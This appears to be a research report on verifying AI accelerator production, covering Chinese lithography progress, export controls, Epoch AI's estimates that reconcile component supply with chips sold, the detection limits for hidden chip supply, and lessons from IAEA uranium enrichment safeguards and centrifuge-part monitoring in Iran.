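Lithography machines made by a Chinese industry would not appear in ASML's records. China is much closer to having such an industry for DUV than for EUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines (the most advanced kind, with a film of water between lens and wafer) and was moving towards limited commercial use. Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their tools. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that China's flagship machine still relies on a kind of lens that Zeiss sells only to ASML. In March, Patel expected China to have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 and thought it might then make about 100 a year, but called the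 number a shot in the dark.

Chinese-made EUV machines are further off. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source that it says has 90% domestic parts. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the light source is three to five years from mass production. Patel puts the source in ASML's machines at about 500 watts. If throughput were proportional to source power, a machine that now processes 220 wafers per hour would process about 7 with the Chinese source.

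A working source is also only one part of a machine. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are futile. Patel, however, expects working Chinese machines by 2030, though not in large numbers. ASML's history supports some caution about both dates, because its progress was slow for years and then fast. Its EUV machines processed little more than 10 wafers an hour in 2014 and reached 170 to 175 by 2019.

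Monitors should therefore not assume that Chinese fabs will have no EUV capacity after about 2030. A machine built in China would not appear on any foreign shipping list, so monitors should look for signs of it among its suppliers, such as makers of mirrors and high-power lasers.

### Export controls in late 2026

Export controls are currently a major reason EUV machines stay where monitors can count them. Patel says ASML earns all of its EUV revenue outside China. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in 2023. ASML now needs a Dutch licence to export immersion DUV machines outside the EU, and in November 2025 the EU extended that requirement to all its member states. The Netherlands added some measurement and inspection tools to its export controls in January 2025.

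These controls did not remove the DUV machines that Chinese fabs already had, which a US bill, the MATCH Act, targets. The bill would cover immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they did not, the United States would apply its controls to their tools. The ban on support would cover repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

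The Dutch government told Politico in November that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the issue with President Trump at the G20 summit in December.

In July, US lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China, apparently including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet published or passed the final text, so it was still unclear whether the servicing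 ban would become law.

A ban on servicing China's DUV machines would have mixed effects for production monitoring. Without ASML's parts and engineers, the machines would probably break down more often and print fewer wafers, at least until Chinese firms learned to maintain them. But ASML would also lose its regular contact with the machines, which provides much of what outsiders know about how many are running and how heavily they are used.

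## Reconciling the counts and reading the gap

Wafers, memory stacks and packages all end up in the same accelerators, so an analyst who knows how many accelerators the industry sold can work out how much of each component it should have used and compare that with what the suppliers made. Epoch AI's model, launched in May 2026, does this from public information for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. The supply that no known chip accounts for is called the residual. It always has some innocent causes, so a monitor needs to know how large a residual would suggest other causes.

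### From chips sold to components used

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the number of accelerators each designer sold in a quarter and shifts those sales back to when the components were used. The shift is ten weeks for logic wafers and eight for HBM and packaging. Eight weeks is roughly two-thirds of a quarter, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the HBM and packaging to the quarter before the sale and one-third to the quarter of the sale.

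The table applies that split to Epoch AI's estimates for Trainium2, Amazon's AI chip.

| Quarter of 2025 | Trainium2 chips sold | Chips' worth of HBM and packaging used |
|---|---|---|
| First | 210,000 | 237,000 |
| Second | 250,000 | 277,000 |
| Third | 290,000 | 320,000 |
| Fourth | 335,000 | 372,000 |
| Year | 1,085,000 | 1,205,000 |

Amazon's suppliers used 11% more components in 2025 than its sales for the year would suggest, only because sales were growing. The fourth-quarter figure also depends on a forecast, because two-thirds of that quarter's components went into chips that Amazon would not deploy until early 2026. Epoch AI projected that Amazon would deploy 390,000 chips in early 2026, give or take 30%, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of 294,000 to 450,000 for the fourth quarter.

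Sales figures also leave out chips that a company has made but not sold. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $21.4 billion of inventory. To estimate how many chips this includes, Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of it to GPUs, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue, and divides that amount by an estimated production cost per chip. It uses production cost because accountants value inventory at cost, so dividing by the selling price would give far too few chips.

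Unfinished chips are harder to account for, since some have used only a logic die and others have used memory and packaging too. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Nvidia's work in process had reached the packaging stage, with a range of 55% to 82%, but it assumed 50% in a separate calculation.

Some finished chips went unsold for months. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which it probably intended for China. They contained about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, which at an illustrative $15 per gigabyte cost $1.5 billion, or 4% of the year's world supply. If Epoch AI had relied on sales alone, this memory would have appeared to be missing. Epoch AI spreads production of these H200s over 2025, with the largest share, 45%, in the third quarter. It also adds back the H20 chips that Nvidia wrote down in 2025, and dates roughly half of their components to the last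 quarter of 2024.

An analyst can also count the same chip twice. Epoch AI leaves out the chips AMD had not finished by the end of 2025, because they became sales in early 2026 that Epoch AI had already counted toward 2025. It adds the finished chips still unsold in March 2026, along with memory that AMD had bought but not yet attached to a chip. AMD does not say how much of its $2.5 billion of finished goods is AI chips. Epoch AI estimates 15% to 70%, or about $0.4 billion to $1.75 billion. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold those companies' inventory, so Epoch AI probably understates what the two used.

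The model then converts chips into logic wafers, packaging wafers and gigabytes of HBM with the formulas given for each component. It multiplies the gigabytes of each HBM generation by that generation's price, because the world supply is known only in dollars.

### Why the scarce components make the sharper test

In 2025 the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 10% of advanced logic wafers. The last column of the table converts the remainder into accelerators like the B300, which has two logic dies and 288 GB of HBM. It uses the same die yield (67%), packages per wafer (14) and packaging yield (95%) as before, and an HBM price of $15 per gigabyte.

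| Component | World supply in 2025 | Used by the four designers | Residual | Accelerators the residual could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.83 million wafers | 10% | 3.45 million wafers | 66 million |
| CoWoS at TSMC | about 640,000 wafers | 87% | 83,000 wafers | 1.1 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | $3.5 billion | 0.8 million |

The logic residual is useless as a limit, because 66 million is many times the number of such accelerators in the world. Logic supply is also flexible because, as Epoch AI points out, a designer who wants more wafers can outbid a phone maker for them without waiting for a new fab. A secret buyer could do the same.

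An accelerator of this type needs all three components, so the smallest residual sets the limit. On these figures, about 0.8 million B300-type accelerators could have been made outside the four designers in 2025, if all the spare HBM had gone into them. For chips with less memory, packaging becomes the limit. The spare HBM would have been enough for 2.8 million H100s, but the spare CoWoS capacity could have packaged only about 2.1 million.

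The most informative component can change within a year. Packaging was the scarcest component in the winter of 2024–25, but by the last quarter of 2025 the four designers used 97% of HBM and 84% of CoWoS packaging.

### What a residual can contain

Epoch AI's tables list the residual as "Other". As with logic wafers, it combines idle capacity, errors in the estimates and purchases by designers that the model does not track. It can also include stocks held by partners.

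The makeup of the residual differs by component because the supply figures measure different things. Epoch AI measures CoWoS supply as capacity, so idle lines add to the residual. It measures HBM supply as suppliers' revenue, so unless the estimates are wrong, somebody paid for the HBM in the residual. That makes an HBM residual worth investigating. But memory that a supplier sold off the books would be missing from its revenue, and therefore from the residual.

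A residual of zero does not prove that the four designers used everything, because overestimating their use by 5% would hide a secret buyer who took the same amount.

Gaps can also come from definitions. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues still think many of the servers are AI servers, because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far above the price of an ordinary server.

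### The HBM stockpile of late 2024

In the last quarter of 2024, the HBM residual reached 36% of world supply, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. (Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives about 38%.) Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling before the US export controls took effect at the end of December.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent customers in China about 7 million stacks in that month alone. Epoch AI assumes that most were 16 GB stacks of HBM2e, an older generation, because Huawei's Ascend 910B carries 64 GB in four stacks. At 16 GB each and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the 7 million stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and nearly two-thirds of the residual. At 24 GB each, they would have cost $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, or 76% to 95% of the residual.

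In the first quarter of 2025 the residual fell to 15%, or about $940 million. Subtracting Samsung's December shipments from the residual for the last quarter of 2024 leaves 13% to 17% of that quarter's supply, so the two quarters look similar once the stockpiling is removed.

The residual's drop in early 2025 is better evidence than its rise in late 2024. The four designers had used 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was already about a third of supply before the rush. It grew from $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion, but its share hardly changed because the whole market was growing. Chinese companies had been large buyers all year. In early 2025 the market shrank by about $1 billion while the four designers bought about $0.7 billion more, so the residual fell by about $1.7 billion.

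In the quarter when 36% of HBM had no known user, only 2% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was left over, so someone was buying memory without packaging it at TSMC, either to store it or to have it packaged elsewhere. At four stacks each, 7 million stacks would supply about 1.7 million Ascend 910Bs after packaging losses. That is close to the 2 million or so dies that TSMC probably made for Sophgo, which suggests that the memory and the dies may belong to the same supply chain.

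The episode is encouraging for monitors, but it was an easy case. The sales were legal until the controls took effect, so nobody had a reason to hide them. Epoch AI also built its model more than a year later, when the stockpiling was already well known. The residual showed that some buyer was missing, but identifying the buyer required SemiAnalysis's information about Samsung's exports.

### How well the estimates hold up

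Epoch AI compares its CoWoS figures with those of other analysts, mainly the bank JP Morgan and the research firm Global Semi Research.

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Global Semi Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | – |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | – |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | – |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | – |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 80,000 |

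Most of the figures agree within 10%. JP Morgan's higher numbers for Google may include chips that Broadcom, Google's supplier, makes for other customers such as Meta. The comparisons are not fully independent. For example, Epoch AI gets some of its capacity benchmarks and some of the market shares it uses as checks from the trade site SemiWiki.

Two estimates can agree closely on each designer's share and still differ widely on the residual. TrendForce puts the shares of 2025's HBM at 68% for Nvidia, 10% for AMD, 9% for Google and 8% for Amazon. Epoch AI's figures are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. No designer's share differs by more than three points, but TrendForce's shares add up to 95% and Epoch AI's to 90%, so the residual is 5% in the first estimate and 10% in the second.

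Revising the estimate for a single product can have a similar effect. In March 2026, shortly before the components model came out, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed more about them, according to its *Changelog*. If each chip carried 96 GB, the 1.1 million chips removed from the estimate would have held about $1.6 billion of HBM, as much as Samsung's December shipments to China.

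Epoch AI handles such uncertainty by running the model 10,000 times, each time drawing yields, prices, delays and other inputs at random from their plausible ranges. In some runs the four designers use more of a component than the world made, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole this happens in about 5% of runs for HBM and almost never for CoWoS, so Epoch AI thinks the annual residuals are probably real.

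It rates the quarterly ones as less reliable and describes two as fragile. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated CoWoS use was so close to supply that it exceeded supply in many of the model's runs. The HBM figure for the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on Nvidia's year-end inventory, most of which the model assigns to that quarter. Nvidia's financial year also ends almost four weeks after the calendar year, so some of that inventory probably used components from January 2026. The HBM residual for the quarter is only 3%, and a small change in these assumptions could double it or turn it negative.

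### How large a gap must be

A monitor has to decide in advance how large a gap will count as suspicious. Let σ be the standard error of the gap, the typical size of the error in measuring it. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing is wrong, the measured gap will exceed 1.645σ 5% of the time, so raising an alarm above that level gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A real gap of exactly 1.645σ would set off the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. To be caught 95% of the time, the real gap has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

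$$G = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma \approx 3.3\,\sigma$$

If σ is 5% of the HBM supply, the smallest gap that a monitor would reliably catch is 16.5% of supply. TrendForce forecast enough HBM in 2026 for about 12.4 million accelerators with 288 GB each, so that gap would be about 2 million accelerators. A gap of 620,000 accelerators, or 1σ, would set off the alarm 26% of the time. Hiding 100,000 would set it off about 7% of the time, barely more often than hiding none.

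The assumed σ of 5% is realistic for an outsider, though perhaps a little optimistic. If 5% of Epoch AI's runs for 2025 put HBM use above supply, and the central residual is 10%, then 10% is about 1.645σ and σ is about 6%. The reliable limit would then be 20% of supply, or 2.5 million accelerators. Samsung's December 2024 shipments to China, at 18% to 22% of that quarter's supply, were therefore close to the smallest event that an outsider could expect to notice this way.

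Several things make the real limit worse:

- The test compares the residual with what innocent buyers would normally leave, not with zero. A monitor who is unsure how much HBM Meta or Microsoft bought has to include that uncertainty in σ.
- A monitor who tests three components every quarter runs 12 tests a year. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Reducing the false-alarm rate of each test to 1% raises the required gap to about 4σ, or 2.5 million accelerators at a 5% error.
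- When σ is a fixed percentage, the limit grows with the industry. The growth that TrendForce forecasts for 2027 would raise the 2 million to more than 3 million.

Testing a full year instead of a single quarter reduces timing errors, because a component that the model assigns to the wrong quarter usually still falls in the right year. It doesn't reduce errors from a wrong price or yield that distorts every quarter in the same direction.

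Access to factory records would reduce σ, but a monitor would need records from both ends. The gap has two sources of error, the estimate of supply and the estimate of use, and if they are independent they combine as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{supply}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{use}}^2}$$

Errors of 4% and 3%, added in quadrature, give a total of 5%. If the memory makers opened their records and the 4% supply error fell to zero, σ would still be 3%, and the limit would still be about 1.2 million accelerators. To lower it further, the packaging plants would have to open their records too.

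| Standard error, as a share of 2026 HBM supply | Gap caught 95% of the time | Accelerators with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5% | 2.0 million |
| 1% | 3.3% | 410,000 |
| 0.25% | 0.8% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 41,000 |

To reliably catch 100,000 accelerators, a monitor would need an error of about 0.25%, 20 times smaller than the outsider's.

Exact records could do far better, because stacks are separate objects that a plant can number and count. The 2026 supply is about 104 million stacks of 36 GB. Suppose a clerk miscounts by one stack for every 10,000, and is equally likely to count one too many or one too few. The roughly 10,400 mistakes would mostly cancel, leaving a standard error of about 100 stacks. The smallest gap a monitor could reliably catch would be about 340 stacks, enough for about 40 accelerators.

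If the counts were perfect, even one missing stack would be a discrepancy. The formula would no longer be useful, because it covers only honest mistakes, and the main risk would be false records. A packaging plant could still declare working accelerators as failures, and its books would match its suppliers'. Nuclear inspectors face the same statistical kind of measurement error, but they can never reduce it to zero because uranium is a bulk material that they must weigh and sample.

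### The H200 rule

A US regulation already depends on this kind of accounting. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to export the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the applicant meets the conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule covers chips below set limits on memory bandwidth and on total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed.

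Three of the conditions concern quantities, and the applicant must provide supporting data:

- Exports must not delay any US customer's order for the applicant's advanced chips.
- Making the chips for China must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- The total processing performance exported to China and Macau must not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product since its launch.

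An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications.

The 50% limit is the easiest to verify. Every H200 has the same rated performance, so the limit is half the number of H200s that US customers have received. Even so, outsiders disagree about that number. Bloomberg reported that up to 1 million H200s could go to China, from which Epoch AI inferred a total of about 2 million. But Epoch AI itself estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 1.3 million by the start of 2026 and still held 700,000. If US customers had received all 1.3 million, the limit at that time would have been 650,000.

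The foundry condition requires a conversion like the one in Epoch AI's model. An H200 uses about half as much logic, memory and packaging as a B300, so a million new H200s for China would use roughly as much of each as 500,000 B300s.

It is harder to say whether those B300s would otherwise have existed. The 700,000 H200s in stock were already built, so exporting them would take nothing from current production. New H200s would compete with Blackwell chips for HBM, but less directly for packaging, because they use CoWoS-S, which reportedly had spare capacity in mid-2025 when Blackwell's CoWoS-L was short. The rule refers to foundry capacity, but HBM comes from memory makers, so on a plain reading the condition leaves out the component that was scarcest. A memory shortage that delayed US orders would still breach the condition on delays.

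Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using the model to check the foundry condition. As of late November 2026, its data still ended with 2025, before the rule took effect.

BIS approved licences to sell 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments, and several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. China's government restricts the imports, partly to reduce its dependence on US technology.

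In November, Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, the price would have been at most $4,000 each, barely above the $3,480 that Epoch AI estimates an H200 costs to make. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high, and only shipment records could show which.

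The January rule was still in force in early December 2026. Faisal reports that the defence bill before Congress would bar sales of the newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Washington continues to consider H200 exports case by case.

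## Safeguards at uranium enrichment plants, compared with chip plants

Inspectors have checked material balances at uranium enrichment plants since the 1980s, and Baker's scheme for declaring chips borrows from their methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, calls these checks safeguards. They are meant to reveal whether anyone has taken uranium from a civilian plant, or secretly misused the plant, to make a weapon.

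### What inspectors do at a centrifuge plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Most power reactors need 2% to 5%, and a nuclear weapon needs about 90%. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for IAEA inspectors, describes how a plant raises the share of U-235. Uranium arrives in steel cylinders that hold about 12 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature. The operator heats a cylinder until the contents turn to gas, then feeds the gas through centrifuges, tubes that spin fast enough to push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so the operator links hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade. The product, which is richer in U-235, and the tails, which contain less U-235 than natural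 uranium, come out separately and solidify in other cylinders.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) calculate in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* that uranium at 5% U-235 has received nearly four-fifths of the work needed to bring it to 90%.

Enrichment plants measure their capacity in tonnes of separative work a year. Separative work is a measure of the effort needed to separate isotopes. A 1,000-tonne plant takes in about four full cylinders of feed a week, ships about four of product and stores three of tails. The operator weighs each cylinder on arrival and again after filling or emptying it, on scales that can detect a 1 kg difference in a 14-tonne load. To measure the U-235 in a product cylinder, the operator also heats it until the contents melt and mix, then sends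 a sample of the liquid to a laboratory.

In Whitaker's example, a product cylinder weighs 2,900 kg full and 640 kg empty, so it holds 2,260 kg of uranium hexafluoride. Uranium makes up 67.61% of that weight, and a sample shows that 4.25% of the uranium is U-235. The cylinder therefore holds 2,260 × 0.6761 × 0.0425 = 64.9 kg of U-235.

IAEA inspectors check the operator's figures by reweighing some of the cylinders, measuring the radiation that comes through the steel and sending their own samples for analysis. The number of cylinders to check is

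$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/m}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of cylinders, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a false one, and *m* is the number the operator would have to falsify to hide the quantity of concern. For example, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, model a plant of 3,000 tonnes that fills 318 product cylinders a year with about 69 kg of U-235 each. To hide 75 kg, the operator would have to falsify two. For an even chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors need to check 94.

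Once a year the operator measures all the uranium in the plant and closes the material balance. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the difference between the recorded and the measured stock *material unaccounted for*. This is the same quantity as *D* in the balance for the invented packaging plant. At an enrichment plant, it is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything, because every weight and laboratory result has a small error, some uranium stays behind in "empty" cylinders, and some reacts with the metal of the pipes.

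To judge whether a difference matters, the IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive after losses in manufacturing. For U-235, it is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more) and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives detection goals based on these amounts. Inspectors should have a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of 75 kg of U-235 in low-enriched uranium, and should detect the secret production of 25 kg in highly enriched uranium within a month, with "high confidence".

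Highly enriched uranium that an operator made in secret would not appear in the material balance, so inspectors also visit the cascade halls unannounced, and the operator must let them in within two hours. A hall in normal operation contains almost nothing but rows of centrifuges and pipes. Inspectors look for things that should not be there, such as uranium cylinders or a portable feeding cart, which the operator could use to run one cascade separately from the rest of the plant.

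Inspectors also take swipe samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth. When uranium hexafluoride escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles that settle nearby. A laboratory can measure the U-235 in those particles and show whether the plant has enriched uranium further than it declared. The IAEA adopted this method after Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards that it began in 1993.

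### The accounting error at a large plant

The IAEA expects the annual balance at an enrichment plant to have a standard error of 0.2% of the material that passes through, the smallest error it expects at any type of plant that processes nuclear material in bulk. The table gives the errors that Boyer and colleagues calculated for plants of different sizes. The IAEA treats a difference of three standard errors as a sign of diversion, so the last column shows the diversion that would reach that threshold half the time.

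| Capacity (tonnes of separative work a year) | U-235 fed in per year | Standard error | Standard error in significant quantities | Diversion caught half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13,000 kg | 26 kg | 0.35 | 78 kg |
| 3,000 | 38,000 kg | 76 kg | 1.0 | 228 kg |
| 6,000 | 76,000 kg | 152 kg | 2.0 | 456 kg |
| 9,000 | 110,000 kg | 220 kg | 2.9 | 660 kg |

The balance meets the goal of a 50% chance of detecting 75 kg only at plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes. In 2010 most operators of large plants were expanding to 5,000 or 6,000 tonnes, and the French plant Georges Besse II was to reach 8,200. An operator could take six significant quantities a year from a 6,000-tonne plant with only a 50% chance of being detected through the balance. The chance of detection would reach 95% only if the operator took more than nine.

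Better scales would barely reduce the error in an enrichment plant's uranium accounting. Garner and Whitaker estimate in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data* that weighing errors at a 4,000-tonne plant add up to 2.27 kg of U-235 a year, while 0.2% of the U-235 in its feed is about 89 kg. Much of the remaining error probably comes from measuring the enrichment, since laboratory results have errors of 0.1% to 0.5%.

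An operator who keeps a theft within this error does not need to falsify any records. To steal more, the operator has to falsify them and hope that inspectors check other cylinders. The IAEA's glossary lists overstating discards as one way to falsify records, which is equivalent to a chip plant reporting good chips as scrap.

### The undeclared-feed gap

The rules for visiting cascade halls come from the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from November 1980 to March 1983. Its members were the United States, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They agreed on measures against the theft of declared uranium and the secret production of highly enriched uranium.

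They did not deal with undeclared feed. An operator could bring in unreported uranium, enrich it to 5% and remove the product and tails without recording them. The balance would still close, as it did for the hypothetical packaging plant with a secret night shift. A hidden plant could then enrich the product to 90% with about a quarter of the separative work it would need if it started from natural uranium.

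According to Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the IAEA did not address this problem "in earnest" until April 2005, 22 years after the agreement. It then introduced a model approach that combines random inspections with a "mailbox", which two Brookhaven researchers had proposed in 1984. The mailbox is a tamper-resistant computer where the operator enters plant data every day. To detect undeclared feed, the Brookhaven team proposed that these entries list every cylinder connected to the process, with its weight, station and time of connection. Inspectors would arrive at short notice and compare the plant with the latest entries to find any undeclared cylinders. Cameras would show whether anyone had removed one while the inspectors were on their way.

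The chance of catching undeclared feed depends on how long the extra cylinders are connected:

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{T}{T_0}\right)^r$$

*T* is the number of days of cheating, *T₀* is the number of days on which the operator might cheat, and *r* is the number of random inspections. In the team's example, the operator of a 1,000-tonne plant has understated its capacity by 20% and needs 19 days to make one significant quantity with the hidden capacity. If the operator might cheat on any of 351 days, 13 inspections a year give a 51% chance of detecting the cheating.

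A larger plant, of 6,000 tonnes, would need only about three days if its capacity were understated by the same percentage. Thirteen inspections would then give an 11% chance, and a 50% chance would take about 80 inspections. The Los Alamos group similarly concluded that, for highly enriched uranium, unannounced visits work only if making a significant quantity takes 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants.

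At Georges Besse II, continuous measurement has replaced monthly inspector visits, so the operator no longer has to hold cylinders until inspectors come. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues explain in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* that the operator's scales at every feed and withdrawal station send a reading every 10 minutes to servers under the inspectors' control. Software adds up the flows, so an undeclared cylinder feeding the process would create an imbalance. Since the IAEA adopted the system in November 2020, it has cut its inspection days by 60%. Euratom has kept its effort unchanged, and unannounced visits continue, partly to confirm that the data are genuine.

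The operator, inspectors and French authorities spent 12 years developing the system. They limited the frequency of the readings to protect commercial and technical secrets, but if inspectors received only one reading a day, a cylinder could lose much of its contents before they saw its first weight. Garner and Whitaker calculate that daily readings at their 4,000-tonne plant would distort the annual balance by 3,563 kg of U-235, and readings every four hours by 83 kg, still more than a significant quantity. They recommend a reading at least every three hours.

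### Counting centrifuge parts in Iran

The closest nuclear match to counting AI chips at the factory is the monitoring of centrifuge parts in Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear activities in return for sanctions relief, the IAEA monitored the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes (the parts that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of a rotor). Knowing how many of these parts existed and where they were would make it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant. Like AI chips, the parts are separate objects that come from a few known production sites and matter because of what their owner could do with them later.

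Inspectors need *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where items have been, kept by seals, cameras or the inspectors' own presence. Erästö's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on Iran's nuclear programme* describes how the IAEA lost this continuity in Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to breach the deal's limits in 2019. By February 2021 Iran was making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA had not kept under continuous surveillance, so inspectors could not match the number of tubes to the supply of material.

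On 23 February 2021 Iran ended the transparency measures it had accepted under the deal. A temporary arrangement kept the IAEA's cameras running, but Iran would not release the recordings until the parties restored the deal. Inspectors had to replace the cameras' storage every three months. The arrangement's status became uncertain when an extension expired on 24 June.

The day before, a drone had attacked a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran blamed Israel and removed all four of the IAEA's cameras from the workshop, suggesting that the attackers had used them. The IAEA rejected the accusation. In September Iran let inspectors service their equipment everywhere except Karaj, and it turned them away from the workshop three times that autumn (Davenport 2021, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*). By November the workshop had reportedly made parts for about 170 centrifuges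 with no cameras in place. Officials told The Wall Street Journal they had no evidence that Iran had diverted any of the parts, but without camera records the IAEA could not rule it out.

Iran agreed to new cameras in December 2021, then announced the next month that it would move production to Isfahan. Inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and put cameras in the new workshop. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that the agency could not tell whether production there had begun, because it had no access to the recordings. The seals were more useful. When Iran moved the Karaj machines to Natanz in April, inspectors found them still sealed and so knew they were not running.

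Inspections of Iran's uranium continued throughout 2021 because a safeguards agreement separate from the 2015 deal required them. The monitoring of parts depended on the 2015 deal, and Iran could end it within days. War later interrupted the uranium inspections too. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

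An interruption of this kind would leave a much larger number of AI chips uncounted. Chan and colleagues forecast 5.46 million B300s for 2026, so three months without monitoring would leave about 1.4 million unrecorded. Inspectors could reconstruct part of the count from fab and memory makers' records and ask owners to present chips by serial number. Both methods would fail for chips made from undeclared parts, just as the IAEA could not reconstruct a count from carbon fibre it had never tracked.

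### How chip plants differ from enrichment plants

The IAEA distinguishes *item facilities*, where nuclear material stays in separate units, from *bulk handling facilities* such as enrichment plants. At an item facility, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. The same rule would suit a store of finished accelerators with serial numbers. Arms inspectors have also counted whole missiles at factory gates.

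Sampling is also easier when the items are small and numerous. If 100,000 of 5.46 million listed accelerators did not exist, inspectors who asked to see 164 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, according to the IAEA's formula. The test would not detect chips that were missing from the list.

A chip plant's production line is harder to check than an enrichment plant's. Enrichment does not create or destroy U-235, so the amount in the feed must equal the amount in the product and tails, apart from small losses, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of any tails cylinder. No similar rule determines how many of a wafer's dies will work, so a working die can go unnoticed among the failed ones.

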